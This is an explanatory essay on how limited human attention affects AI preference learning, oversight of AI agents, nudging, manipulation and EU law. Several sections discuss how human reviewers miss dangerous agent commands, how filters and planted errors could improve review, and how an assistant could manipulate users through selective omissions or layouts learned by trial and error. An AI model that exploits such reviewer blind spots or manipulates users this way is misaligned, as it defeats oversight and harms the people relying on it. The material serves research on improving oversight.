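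To test their method, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to the people in three datasets of real choices and response times. They simulated those people answering questions until a time budget ran out, and used the learner to predict each person's favourite option. In all three datasets, the learner made fewer mistakes with response times than without them. With response times, it also did better than a learner that used only choices and concentrated on questions whose options were almost equally appealing, partly because people take longer to answer those questions.

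Sawarni and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks, which reward learning for chatbots normally uses. Fitting the reward directly to a prediction of how long each comparison should take would let any error in that prediction distort the reward, so they added a correction that nearly cancels the effect of small errors. Their method recovered rewards more accurately than learning from choices alone in every test, including one with AI-generated images. However, an existing scoring model stood in for the person in that test, and the drift-diffusion model generated all the response times, so the data matched the method's assumptions.

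Response times can reveal haste that choices alone may not. A 73–27 split could come from a cautious person with a weak preference or a hasty person with a strong one. If the hasty person has a quarter of the caution and four times the preference, she produces the same split but decides sixteen times as fast. Response times can't reveal a fact that someone never took in, because v reflects only the difference she perceived. They also can't separate a small difference from a large one that she perceives only dimly, if both produce the same v.

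Response times can also help when people disagree. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A by 1 and 30% prefer answer B by 3. On average they prefer B by 0.2, but if their caution is 1, they choose A 62% of the time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if every labeller is anonymous and answers only once. Their estimator gives more weight to very fast choices and uses the fastest responses to estimate the labellers' caution. It performed as well as a version that was given their caution, both on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones.

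The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which is doubtful for paid labellers. If some of them are rushing to finish, the estimator will mistake their speed for strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a related result for models that adapt to new people from examples. Choice labels alone can't always identify what an unfamiliar kind of person values, but adding response times makes this possible if several annotators share the same values.

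Results with real labellers of chatbot answers are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) only ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so it doesn't matter that some annotators are always quick. This avoids assuming an exact relationship between speed and strength of preference. With simulated response times, the method matched the standard one using 61–83% of the data. But on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, real response times were not a useful signal. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times.

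Measuring the strength of a preference by how much the four people who judged each pair agreed worked better, and raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But if all four judges miss the same penalty clause and prefer the summary that leaves it out, their mistake counts as a strong preference.

A more direct approach is to record what annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements as they compared responses, and found that they were more likely to reread the response they chose. Reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement between annotators. This doesn't show that skipping text is harmless, since two people who skip the same paragraph may well agree. A developer could at least use reading records to identify labels from annotators who never reached the paragraph that mattered.

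### Deciding when to ask

The next approach is to save people's attention for the decisions where it is most useful. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that overseeing AI agents is mainly a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing ordinary programs mainly involves giving commands.

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. An overseer who reviews every action catches 14% of the dangerous ones, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers, so she stops 1.4 on average. If an automated filter instead sends her only the 100 most suspicious actions, she reviews a tenth as many. These include 8 of the dangerous ones, and she catches 60% of those 8, so she stops 4.8 on average.

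This result depends on both the filter and the overseer. If she still caught only 14% of the 8 dangerous actions the filter shows her, she would stop 1.1 of them, fewer than before. She has to catch more than 17.5% of them for the filter to help. The two dangerous actions the filter misses go ahead without review. If she catches 60% of what she is shown, the filter has to find at least 3 of the 10 dangerous actions, and a random sample of 100 would contain only one on average.

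Her catch rate will probably rise because she has less to read and, with 8 dangerous actions in 100 rather than 1, more reason to look. But 60% is a guess. The dangerous actions that reach her may be hard for people to recognise, and she may come to rely on the filter's ranking instead of her own judgment.

Learning to defer is a more formal version of this idea. It trains a classifier along with a rule for handing cases to a human expert. The best rule defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Most versions assume that the expert's accuracy never changes.

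*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne et al., 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, FALCON, uses a curve that links an expert's accuracy to the number of cases they have handled. Accuracy rises while the expert warms up, then declines, slowly at first and then faster, before levelling off. On one of the paper's example curves, an expert handling 100 cases would start at 90% accuracy, peak at close to 100% after five cases, fall to 85% after about 38 and approach 70% after 75.

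FALCON decides whether the AI or the expert should handle each case, based on the case itself and the number of cases already sent to the expert. It learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits, such as 55% to 65%. During training, the penalty for deferring to the expert rises while FALCON defers too often and falls while it defers too rarely.

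FALCON has to plan ahead because asking her a question now makes her later answers worse. Around the 38th case on that curve, each extra case lowers her accuracy on the next by about 0.75 percentage points. If harder cases are coming, it isn't worth sending her a case on which she would be only half a percentage point more accurate than the AI.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image datasets. It was more accurate than earlier methods when the expert handled the same share of cases, and it also worked on fatigue patterns that weren't in its training data. But the experts were simulated, and their accuracy followed the kind of curve that FALCON assumes. When they made errors, they chose each wrong label equally often, and their accuracy fell at the same rate on every kind of case. A tired person might still catch obvious problems and miss only the subtle ones, in which case the system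 should stop sending her subtle cases before it stops sending obvious ones.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and uses this to judge how reliable she is now. It does this with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases. The system doesn't assume a curve for how accuracy changes over time, which is useful because people don't all tire in the same way. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. It also identifies nine annotators in a dataset of simple image labels who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of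 their sessions.

Their system outperformed standard methods on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were again simulated, although their accuracy on the everyday images was based on records of real annotators. When the system stops asking an expert, it also stops getting evidence about her, so it may not detect that she has recovered after a break.

The system also needs feedback on whether the expert was right. A hospital may not learn this for months, and an overseer who approves an agent's commands may never learn it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to get quick feedback on whether the overseer is paying attention.

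Accounting for fatigue may help much less than choosing the right cases. Even if a perfect schedule had kept Anthropic's testers as alert as they were early in their sessions, they would have refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

### Helping judges see more

A judge with three minutes can't read a long contract, but she can check one clause. AI aids try to reduce her work to small checks like this. A critic model points out possible flaws in an answer, ideally quoting the passage that reveals them. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's argument. A summary shortens the material and can link each statement to its source.

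If a critic quotes a 100-word penalty clause that one summary left out, the judge can check it in under half a minute. In Xing's theory, this raises the attention multiplier for that comparison. With a true difference of 4, raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 increases the share of judges who pick the better summary from 60% to 98%. But if the critic confidently complains about a harmless sentence in the better summary, it gives the judge a default against that summary, which could cancel part of the gain.

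The main objection is that what the judge notices then depends on the helper. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 answers contain a serious flaw, and that a judge working alone catches 30% of these flaws, or 6. A critic identifies 14 of the flaws, and she confirms 80% of them. Because she now trusts the critic to find problems, she catches only 10% of the 6 it doesn't mention. The critic raises her total from 6 to 11.8 but lowers the number she catches among the unmentioned flaws from 1.8 to 0.6. If developers then train the answering model on her judgments, they will mostly penalise the flaws that the critic can detect.

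A trial of such an aid should therefore report judges' accuracy separately for cases in which the helper was right, wrong and silent, because an overall average could hide a loss of accuracy in one of them. The trial should also include judges who work alone for the same length of time, because an aid that only makes people spend longer on the task might help no more than giving them extra time.

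Mitchell and colleagues are sceptical of relying on explanations because users rarely engage with every detail, and explanations can be wrong, create misplaced trust or anchor people to the system's view. As one remedy, they suggest having the reviewer record her own view before she sees the AI's. This prevents the AI from influencing her first impression, but it saves her no time because she has to form that impression without help.

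Debate offers another remedy, because the second model has a reason to mention what the first leaves out. As with competing advisers, this works only if one side can recognise the flaw and benefits from exposing it. If both debaters overlook the penalty clause, the judge will probably overlook it too. A helper can also rearrange the facts without leaving any out, for example by placing each of an agent's actions beside its consequences. The judge still has as much to read, but the helper has less power over what she sees.

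### Redesigning human review or automating it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give the needs of human overseers as much weight as the capabilities of agents. They build on the psychologist Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. The skills people need to oversee an agent therefore weaken as they oversee it.

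Their proposals cover how organisations manage oversight as well as how systems request approval. A system could group related actions so that the overseer reviews them together, and ask her at high-stakes moments what would change her mind. Organisations could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could also separate the reviewer from anyone who gains from approval, and stop rewarding people for how much they approve.

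Some of these ideas have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. Monitoring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and they may learn to satisfy the measure instead of paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. One of their proposed warning signs, a fall in review time while approval rates stay the same, could also miss many mistaken approvals. The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment used their full three minutes and still accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained model.

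The case for automation is that software doesn't get tired and can check every action. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. In the invented illustration, if the filter blocked all 100 suspicious actions, it would stop 8 dangerous ones instead of 4.8, but it would also stop 92 harmless ones. Human review in that example mainly lets harmless actions through, and it also lets some dangerous ones through.

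Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks in their own list, for anything that doesn't require judgment, so the disagreement is about what people should do with the rest. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. If better-designed review caught half of those, the two together would catch about 94% of all the dangerous commands, up from just under 90%. But improving the automated check to catch that half would help just as much, without taking up anyone's attention.

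Human review is most justified when a decision depends on information that an automated check lacks. For example, the user may be the only one who knows whether she still needs a database that an agent is about to delete. She can also notice that the agent has misunderstood her request, even when each of its commands looks safe.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They are replying to people who expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, just as users got used to search engines. Training on human preferences relies on ratings from people with the same limits, so it may not provide the safety that others hope will make oversight unnecessary.

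Their paper argues for its proposals but doesn't test them, and much of the research it draws on concerns older kinds of automation. The Anthropic experiment tested an ordinary permission prompt, so it doesn't show how much a redesigned review could achieve. Planted errors could help settle that question. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and an organisation plants 20 more. The overseer then sees a dangerous-looking action about once every 49 actions instead of once every 1,000, which gives her practice and a reason to keep looking. The organisation also learns how many she catches, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones. It makes sense to automate the routine checks first, then use planted errors to find out where human review helps.

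### Changing how choices appear to users

A user choosing a product usually has no trained reviewer to help her, so the page has to direct her attention. A nudge is a feature of how choices are presented that changes what people do without removing options or altering incentives. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a well-known example in which American employers enrolled new staff in a retirement plan automatically and let them opt out, and participation rose from 49% to 86%. The paper also notes that, in terms of rational inattention, nudges can be understood as changes in how much effort it takes a person to find something out.

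Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths turned this idea into a method in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). They built a resource-rational model of how people gather information before choosing. A designer can use such a model to predict what a person will do after seeing each possible set of facts, then show the set with the best expected result, taking the person's effort into account.

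The phone plans show why the model matters. Suppose reading the small print takes effort worth $0.50. A user who suspects a hidden fee reads the small print, and a user who thinks a fee is unlikely doesn't. If Plan X has the fee, a line mentioning it saves $2 for the user who wouldn't have looked, but only the $0.50 of effort for the one who would. A line saying that both plans come with a $200 phone saves neither user anything, even though the amount is much larger.

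*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes how Callaway and colleagues tested their method. Participants chose among five baskets, each containing different amounts of five prizes, and lost 2 points for each hidden amount they uncovered. Six amounts were visible at the start of every game. In some games, all six were random. In others, three were random and the other three were either the most extreme values or the ones the model predicted would help most. Each participant played ten scored games of each kind.

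The comparison is well designed. Everyone played under all three conditions, so differences between people can't explain the results. The games with extreme values test whether the model does better than pointing out whatever is most striking. But the participants all wanted points, and the designers knew what every prize was worth, while a shopping assistant has to infer what its user values, often from choices she made without seeing everything.

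The assistant's developer can't safely replace human participants with language models to make testing cheaper. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* reports recent evidence that AI agents respond more strongly than people do to nudges designed for people. A nudge that works well on simulated shoppers might therefore have much less effect on real ones.

A more basic objection is that the designer of a nudge chooses which way to steer people. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) points out that people enrolled in a plan by default must spend time on a form to get their full choice back. Requiring everyone to fill in the form wouldn't make the choice neutral, because people answer differently when asked what they accept than when asked what they reject. The paper recommends that AI systems instead ask questions that help users think for themselves. A shopping assistant might ask whether the user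 has compared the total costs. This leaves the conclusion to her, but it still directs her attention to cost, and answering takes more effort than reading a line about the fee.

The retirement figures show how much can depend on the default. If the two groups of staff were otherwise alike, about 37 in every 100 joined only because enrolment was automatic. Some of them probably wanted to save and hadn't got round to it, while others may never have noticed that they were enrolled, but we can't tell from the participation rate how many there were of each.

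When the designer isn't sure what a user wants, showing her a fact is safer than setting a default. If her employer refunds fees, she can ignore the line about Plan X's fee. But if the assistant selects Plan Y by default and she doesn't notice, she ends up with the wrong plan.

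## What to aim at when choices fall short of a person's values

An assistant whose user misses relevant information could aim for what she actually chooses, what she would choose if she took in everything relevant, or what she would choose if she also counted the effort of taking it in.

Suppose a person signs every contract without reading it, and reading one takes time worth $10 to her. The first contract carries a 5% chance of a $60 loss that reading would avoid. Reading it would save $3 on average but leave her $7 worse off after counting her time, so she is right to skip it. The second carries a 5% chance of a $1,000 loss, so reading it would save $50 on average. An assistant that goes by her actual choices lets her skip both. One that aims at full attention urges her to read both. One that weighs the effort of reading against the savings urges her to read only the second.

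The deliberative reward in Xing's theory is the full-attention target, because it leaves out the effort that attention takes. This suits a developer who pays judges to find the better answer, because wages cover that effort. But users care about their own time. Xing also defines the deliberative reward by the criterion of whoever commissions the judgment. For a paid judge, that is the developer's criterion, so a developer could measure the deliberative reward perfectly and still not learn what users want.

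If the first contract contains the costly clause, it was still reasonable for her to sign it unread, but her signature isn't evidence that she accepts the clause. What she would choose with full attention is the better standard for working out what she wants, while the effort of reading matters when the assistant is deciding whether to interrupt her.

The assistant can also reduce how much attention a choice takes. Suppose it reads the first contract itself and tells her about the clause only if it finds it, and telling her takes 20 cents' worth of her time. That costs her one cent on average and saves her $3. But if it flags all forty clauses at 25 cents each, she again spends $10 worth of her time.

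In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose that online feeds aim at a person's "considered preferences", the choices she would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. This target requires more than full attention. In their design, a language model ranks content using a description of her goals that she can read and correct, instead of inferring them from clicks. They reject purely chronological feeds partly because these leave all the sorting to the user, which takes attention. Their proposal is untested, and one weakness of a written description is that someone who asks once for "less politics" may never look at the setting again.

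### Discarding choices made in poor conditions

Nobody can observe what a person would choose with full attention, so an assistant has to estimate it from her actual choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a cautious way for economists to do this. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf. One option counts as better than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

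This ranking can't be circular. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she couldn't choose any of them when all three were available, because each would be worse than another.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest telling options from conditions by imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour is part of the option. The time at which a person chooses is a fact about her choosing, so it is a condition. By this test, the type size in which a fee is printed is also a condition. That gives a reason for assuming that people don't value type sizes, as was needed earlier to make sense of the phone user's choices.

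People's choices often don't rank their options, as when a user picks one phone plan if the headline price includes the fee and the other if it doesn't. Bernheim and Rangel would discard any choice made when the person misperceived her options, for example because she noticed only a few of them or forgot what they led to. The evidence that she misperceived them has to come from something other than her choices. In their example, someone picks one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, the choice he made after hearing both descriptions is the better guide.

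Simple evidence can be enough to make a choice suspect. If the phone user can't say what her plan costs in total, we can set aside her choice of plan and rely on the choices she made under the clear headline. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices in good ones. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their behavior when they are watching the traffic shows that they don't want to be hit.

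Bernheim and Rangel doubt that we should resolve a person's conflicting choices by going with the one she makes most often, because the conditions in which she chooses well may be rare. If most shops hide their fees, for example, she will be misled in most of her choices. They also doubt that we should ask her which choice she stands by, because her answer is another choice, made in its own conditions, and we would need a further choice to confirm it. Asking what she knew when she made each choice is more useful, because it helps to show which one to discard.

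If nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, one proposal is to substitute the choices of similar people who understood their options. An assistant could do the same for users who miss a fee by using the choices of users who saw it. But people who read small print may do so because they mind fees more, which would make them a biased sample.

The method also needs a threshold for how much inattention disqualifies a choice. No one attends to everything, so a very strict threshold would exclude every choice, while a lax one would keep choices made by people who were misled. Bernheim and Rangel recommend marking doubtful cases as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change when those cases are included. The threshold is still a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, but people can inspect it and argue about it case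 by case.

### Whether there is an inner self to recover

Deleting a person's poor choices settles what to aim at only if the remaining choices agree. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that they often won't. They criticize the practice of treating inconsistent choices as errors and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those errors. They think this assumes a fully rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would arrive at its preferences.

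One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just been given the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. Both groups could see the mug and the money, so any fact that either group missed is hard to identify, and closer attention wouldn't show which price was the mistake.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. "SuperReasoner" is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this may not settle how much health is worth giving up for the enjoyment. If his reasons don't settle it, he can take whatever is in front without making an error in reasoning. Joe's choice would then depend on the placement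 of the food just as much with full attention as without it.

Attention can even distort a judgment. Infante and colleagues note that people asked how satisfied they are with their lives give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. If an assistant made someone study a small fee for ten minutes, she might care about it more than she would the following week.

Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the critique has limits. They accept that when energy companies sell the same supply at different prices, a customer who pays more has probably made a mistake. The choice between the two phone plans is like this, but the choice between a blunt and a gentle chatbot answer may be more like the one between cake and fruit.

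Infante and colleagues' criticism is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel than against economists who claim to find people's true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel rely on people's choices, and when good choices conflict, they report the conflict. Infante and colleagues' remaining objection is that this method will often give no advice.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned whether corrected preferences lack a psychological basis. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022) avoids the strange psychology of an inner agent by defining corrected preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes met certain standards of consistency, whatever mental process produced them. But this definition doesn't settle whether Joe's corrected preference is for cake or fruit, because always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are equally consistent.

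An assistant therefore has to distinguish a missed fact from an unsettled preference. One way is to check whether a user's choice still depends on the layout once she knows the facts. If it doesn't, the assistant can aim at that stable choice. If it does, she may have no settled preference, in which case collecting more data about her won't reveal one.

### Standards for the assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts informed preferences as a partial target. They work when someone changes her mind because she has learned something, but not when her values themselves change, for instance when she adopts a new way of life or adapts to an addictive environment. Her later preferences may then be no better or worse informed than her earlier ones.

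The paper proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants. If two options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It gives her lasting values priority over a passing request when they conflict, and it may refuse to help her harm others. It would tell Joe about the cake and the fruit and leave the decision to him.

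According to the paper, developers already do something like this when they ask judges whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would like to receive it. Changing the target doesn't make judges more attentive, but it makes their inattention easier to diagnose. A judge who misses a penalty clause has misapplied a standard, and a colleague can check her work, whereas nobody can check whether she has the right tastes.

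Role-based standards can also be easier to enforce. An auditor can check whether an assistant states the full price before a user commits, without working out what that user values. The rule will waste some people's time, and the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences to help with anything more specific. The paper also proposes that everyone affected negotiate the standards. Companies can pay someone to read every clause of a draft, while most users can't, so limited attention could bias the negotiation too.

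Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest how a system might act when people's interests conflict. Contractualism holds that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms is expensive, so the system chooses among cheaper approximations, such as following an existing rule or simulating a negotiation. It picks the method with the highest value of

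expected mutual benefit − cost of the method

In the main formulation, mutual benefit is the product of each party's gain over having no agreement. Suppose that showing a fee gives the buyer a gain of 4 and the seller a gain of 3, while hiding it gives them 2 and 5. The totals are equal, but the products are 12 and 10, so the buyer and seller would agree to show the fee. Following a stored rule that sellers must show fees gives the same answer with almost no effort. Simulating the negotiation would leave only 9 if the effort it takes counts as 3. But in an unusual case where the rule's answer had a product of 2, the simulation would be worth the effort.

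The limited resources here are mainly the AI system's own. But the formula also accounts for the resources used in asking people for information, so an agent could use the same approach to decide when a question is worth a user's attention. Someone would first have to decide how much mutual benefit a minute of the user's time is worth, and the formula gives no natural way to convert between the two.

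Levine and colleagues tested prompts based on this idea on four language models, using 240 cases in which an agent might break a rule. In one, the agent could open a protected file belonging to a collaborator nobody could reach. Models told to follow rules did badly on the hard cases, where breaking the rule would help everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method fell between the other two in both accuracy and length. The researchers had labelled the right answers themselves, using the standard of mutual benefit that the negotiation prompt told models to maximise. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow the method, but it didn't test whether the people affected would accept the results.

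Levine and colleagues count an agreement only if it is free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Their approach therefore depends on a separate account of what manipulation is.

### Where help ends and manipulation begins

Mentioning a fee, setting a default, withholding a distracting detail and profiting from what a user overlooks can all work by changing what she notices. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman and Welch distinguish rational persuasion from "shaping", which uses flaws in people's decision-making to get them to choose a particular option. Mentioning a relevant fee is rational persuasion, but setting a default is shaping, even if it benefits the user, because it relies on inertia rather than giving her a reason.

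An assistant can reduce this problem by stating the default and the reason for it in one line, such as "I've selected Plan Y because its total cost is lower". The user can then check the reason, if she reads the line. A default is even less troubling when it follows her own instruction to pick the cheapest plan.

Withholding a detail is harder to classify, because any useful assistant leaves out most of what it knows. It helps to ask whether the detail could have changed her decision, and whether she would object if she learned that the assistant had left it out. Few people would mind if it didn't mention the colour of the box. Many would object if it concealed poor reception at their home to simplify the choice, even if it had correctly judged that price should matter more. An assistant can make omissions safer by telling her that it has left details out and letting her ask for them. Labelling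 true statements "uncertain", as the teacher did to help the student, goes beyond omission.

Taking advantage of what a user overlooks is manipulation when it works only because she hasn't noticed something that matters to her. Intention is a poor test for AI systems, which can arrive at a manipulative page layout by trial and error. A developer could instead test for manipulation by showing the overlooked fact prominently to a random tenth of users. If 90 in every 100 users sign up when the fact isn't prominent and 30 in every 100 sign up when it is, about 60 in every 100 sign up only because they miss it.

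An assistant can also steer people with true statements. For example, an assistant funded by Plan Y's maker could mention every drawback of Plan X and none of Plan Y's, so the developer should test for missing facts about both plans. Better models of attention won't solve this problem. Optimal nudging uses such a model to choose the most helpful facts, but a company could use the same kind of model to choose the most profitable omissions.

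### The charge of paternalism

Even honest help can be paternalistic if the assistant substitutes its judgment for the user's. The full-attention target is especially open to this criticism, because a user can't easily contradict a claim about what she would want if she were better informed.

One reply is that influence is unavoidable. In an example by Sunstein and Thaler, which Infante and colleagues discuss, a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, so its director may as well arrange the food to benefit the customers. Any assistant that lists options also has to put something first, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the director could instead rotate the dishes or ask customers how to arrange them.

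Sunstein and Thaler also reply that they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well when a person has a clear aim but makes a mistake in pursuing it, as with the energy prices. It works less well for Joe, who has no settled preference. Infante and colleagues use the comparison of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't mistaken about anything, so the parent is overruling a real desire. An assistant that moves the fruit forward for Joe is closer to that parent than to someone correcting an error.

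Giving people information leaves the decision with them only if they can ignore the information. An assistant that won't let a user sign a contract until she has scrolled through all of it overrules her judgment about how to spend her time, and that judgment may have been sound. A short warning that she can dismiss avoids this.

Information isn't always enough, because an agent that takes a thousand actions can't explain each one. The user can agree in advance to let the agent decide, and her consent is the best justification for acting on an estimate of what she wants. But she may also consent without paying attention, as some Claude Code users may have done when they wrote rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Consent is more convincing if the agent asks before doing anything irreversible and occasionally reminds her what she has allowed.

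### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation, but its threshold is high. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

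Ordinary inattention is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so the second ban doesn't protect someone who skips small print because she is busy, though it might protect a person in severe financial difficulty. The first ban protects everyone. It could cover a deceptive layout that led people into ruinous loans, but probably not a hidden $6 fee, because the harm to each person is small.

It is less clear how the first ban applies to a system that learned by trial and error to hide fees. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the company need not have intended significant harm. But the technique must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", and a court would have to decide whether the last description fits a layout that no person chose. The recitals also state that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

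Existing consumer law fits the fee better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding important information, such as extra charges, as potentially misleading. Its usual benchmark is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This benchmark is also a model of human behavior, and it may assume more attention to small print than people usually give.

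Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But an overseer can know about this bias and still miss a dangerous action on the fiftieth prompt, and the article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. It also applies only to high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it would not normally cover a shopping assistant or a coding agent.

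The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
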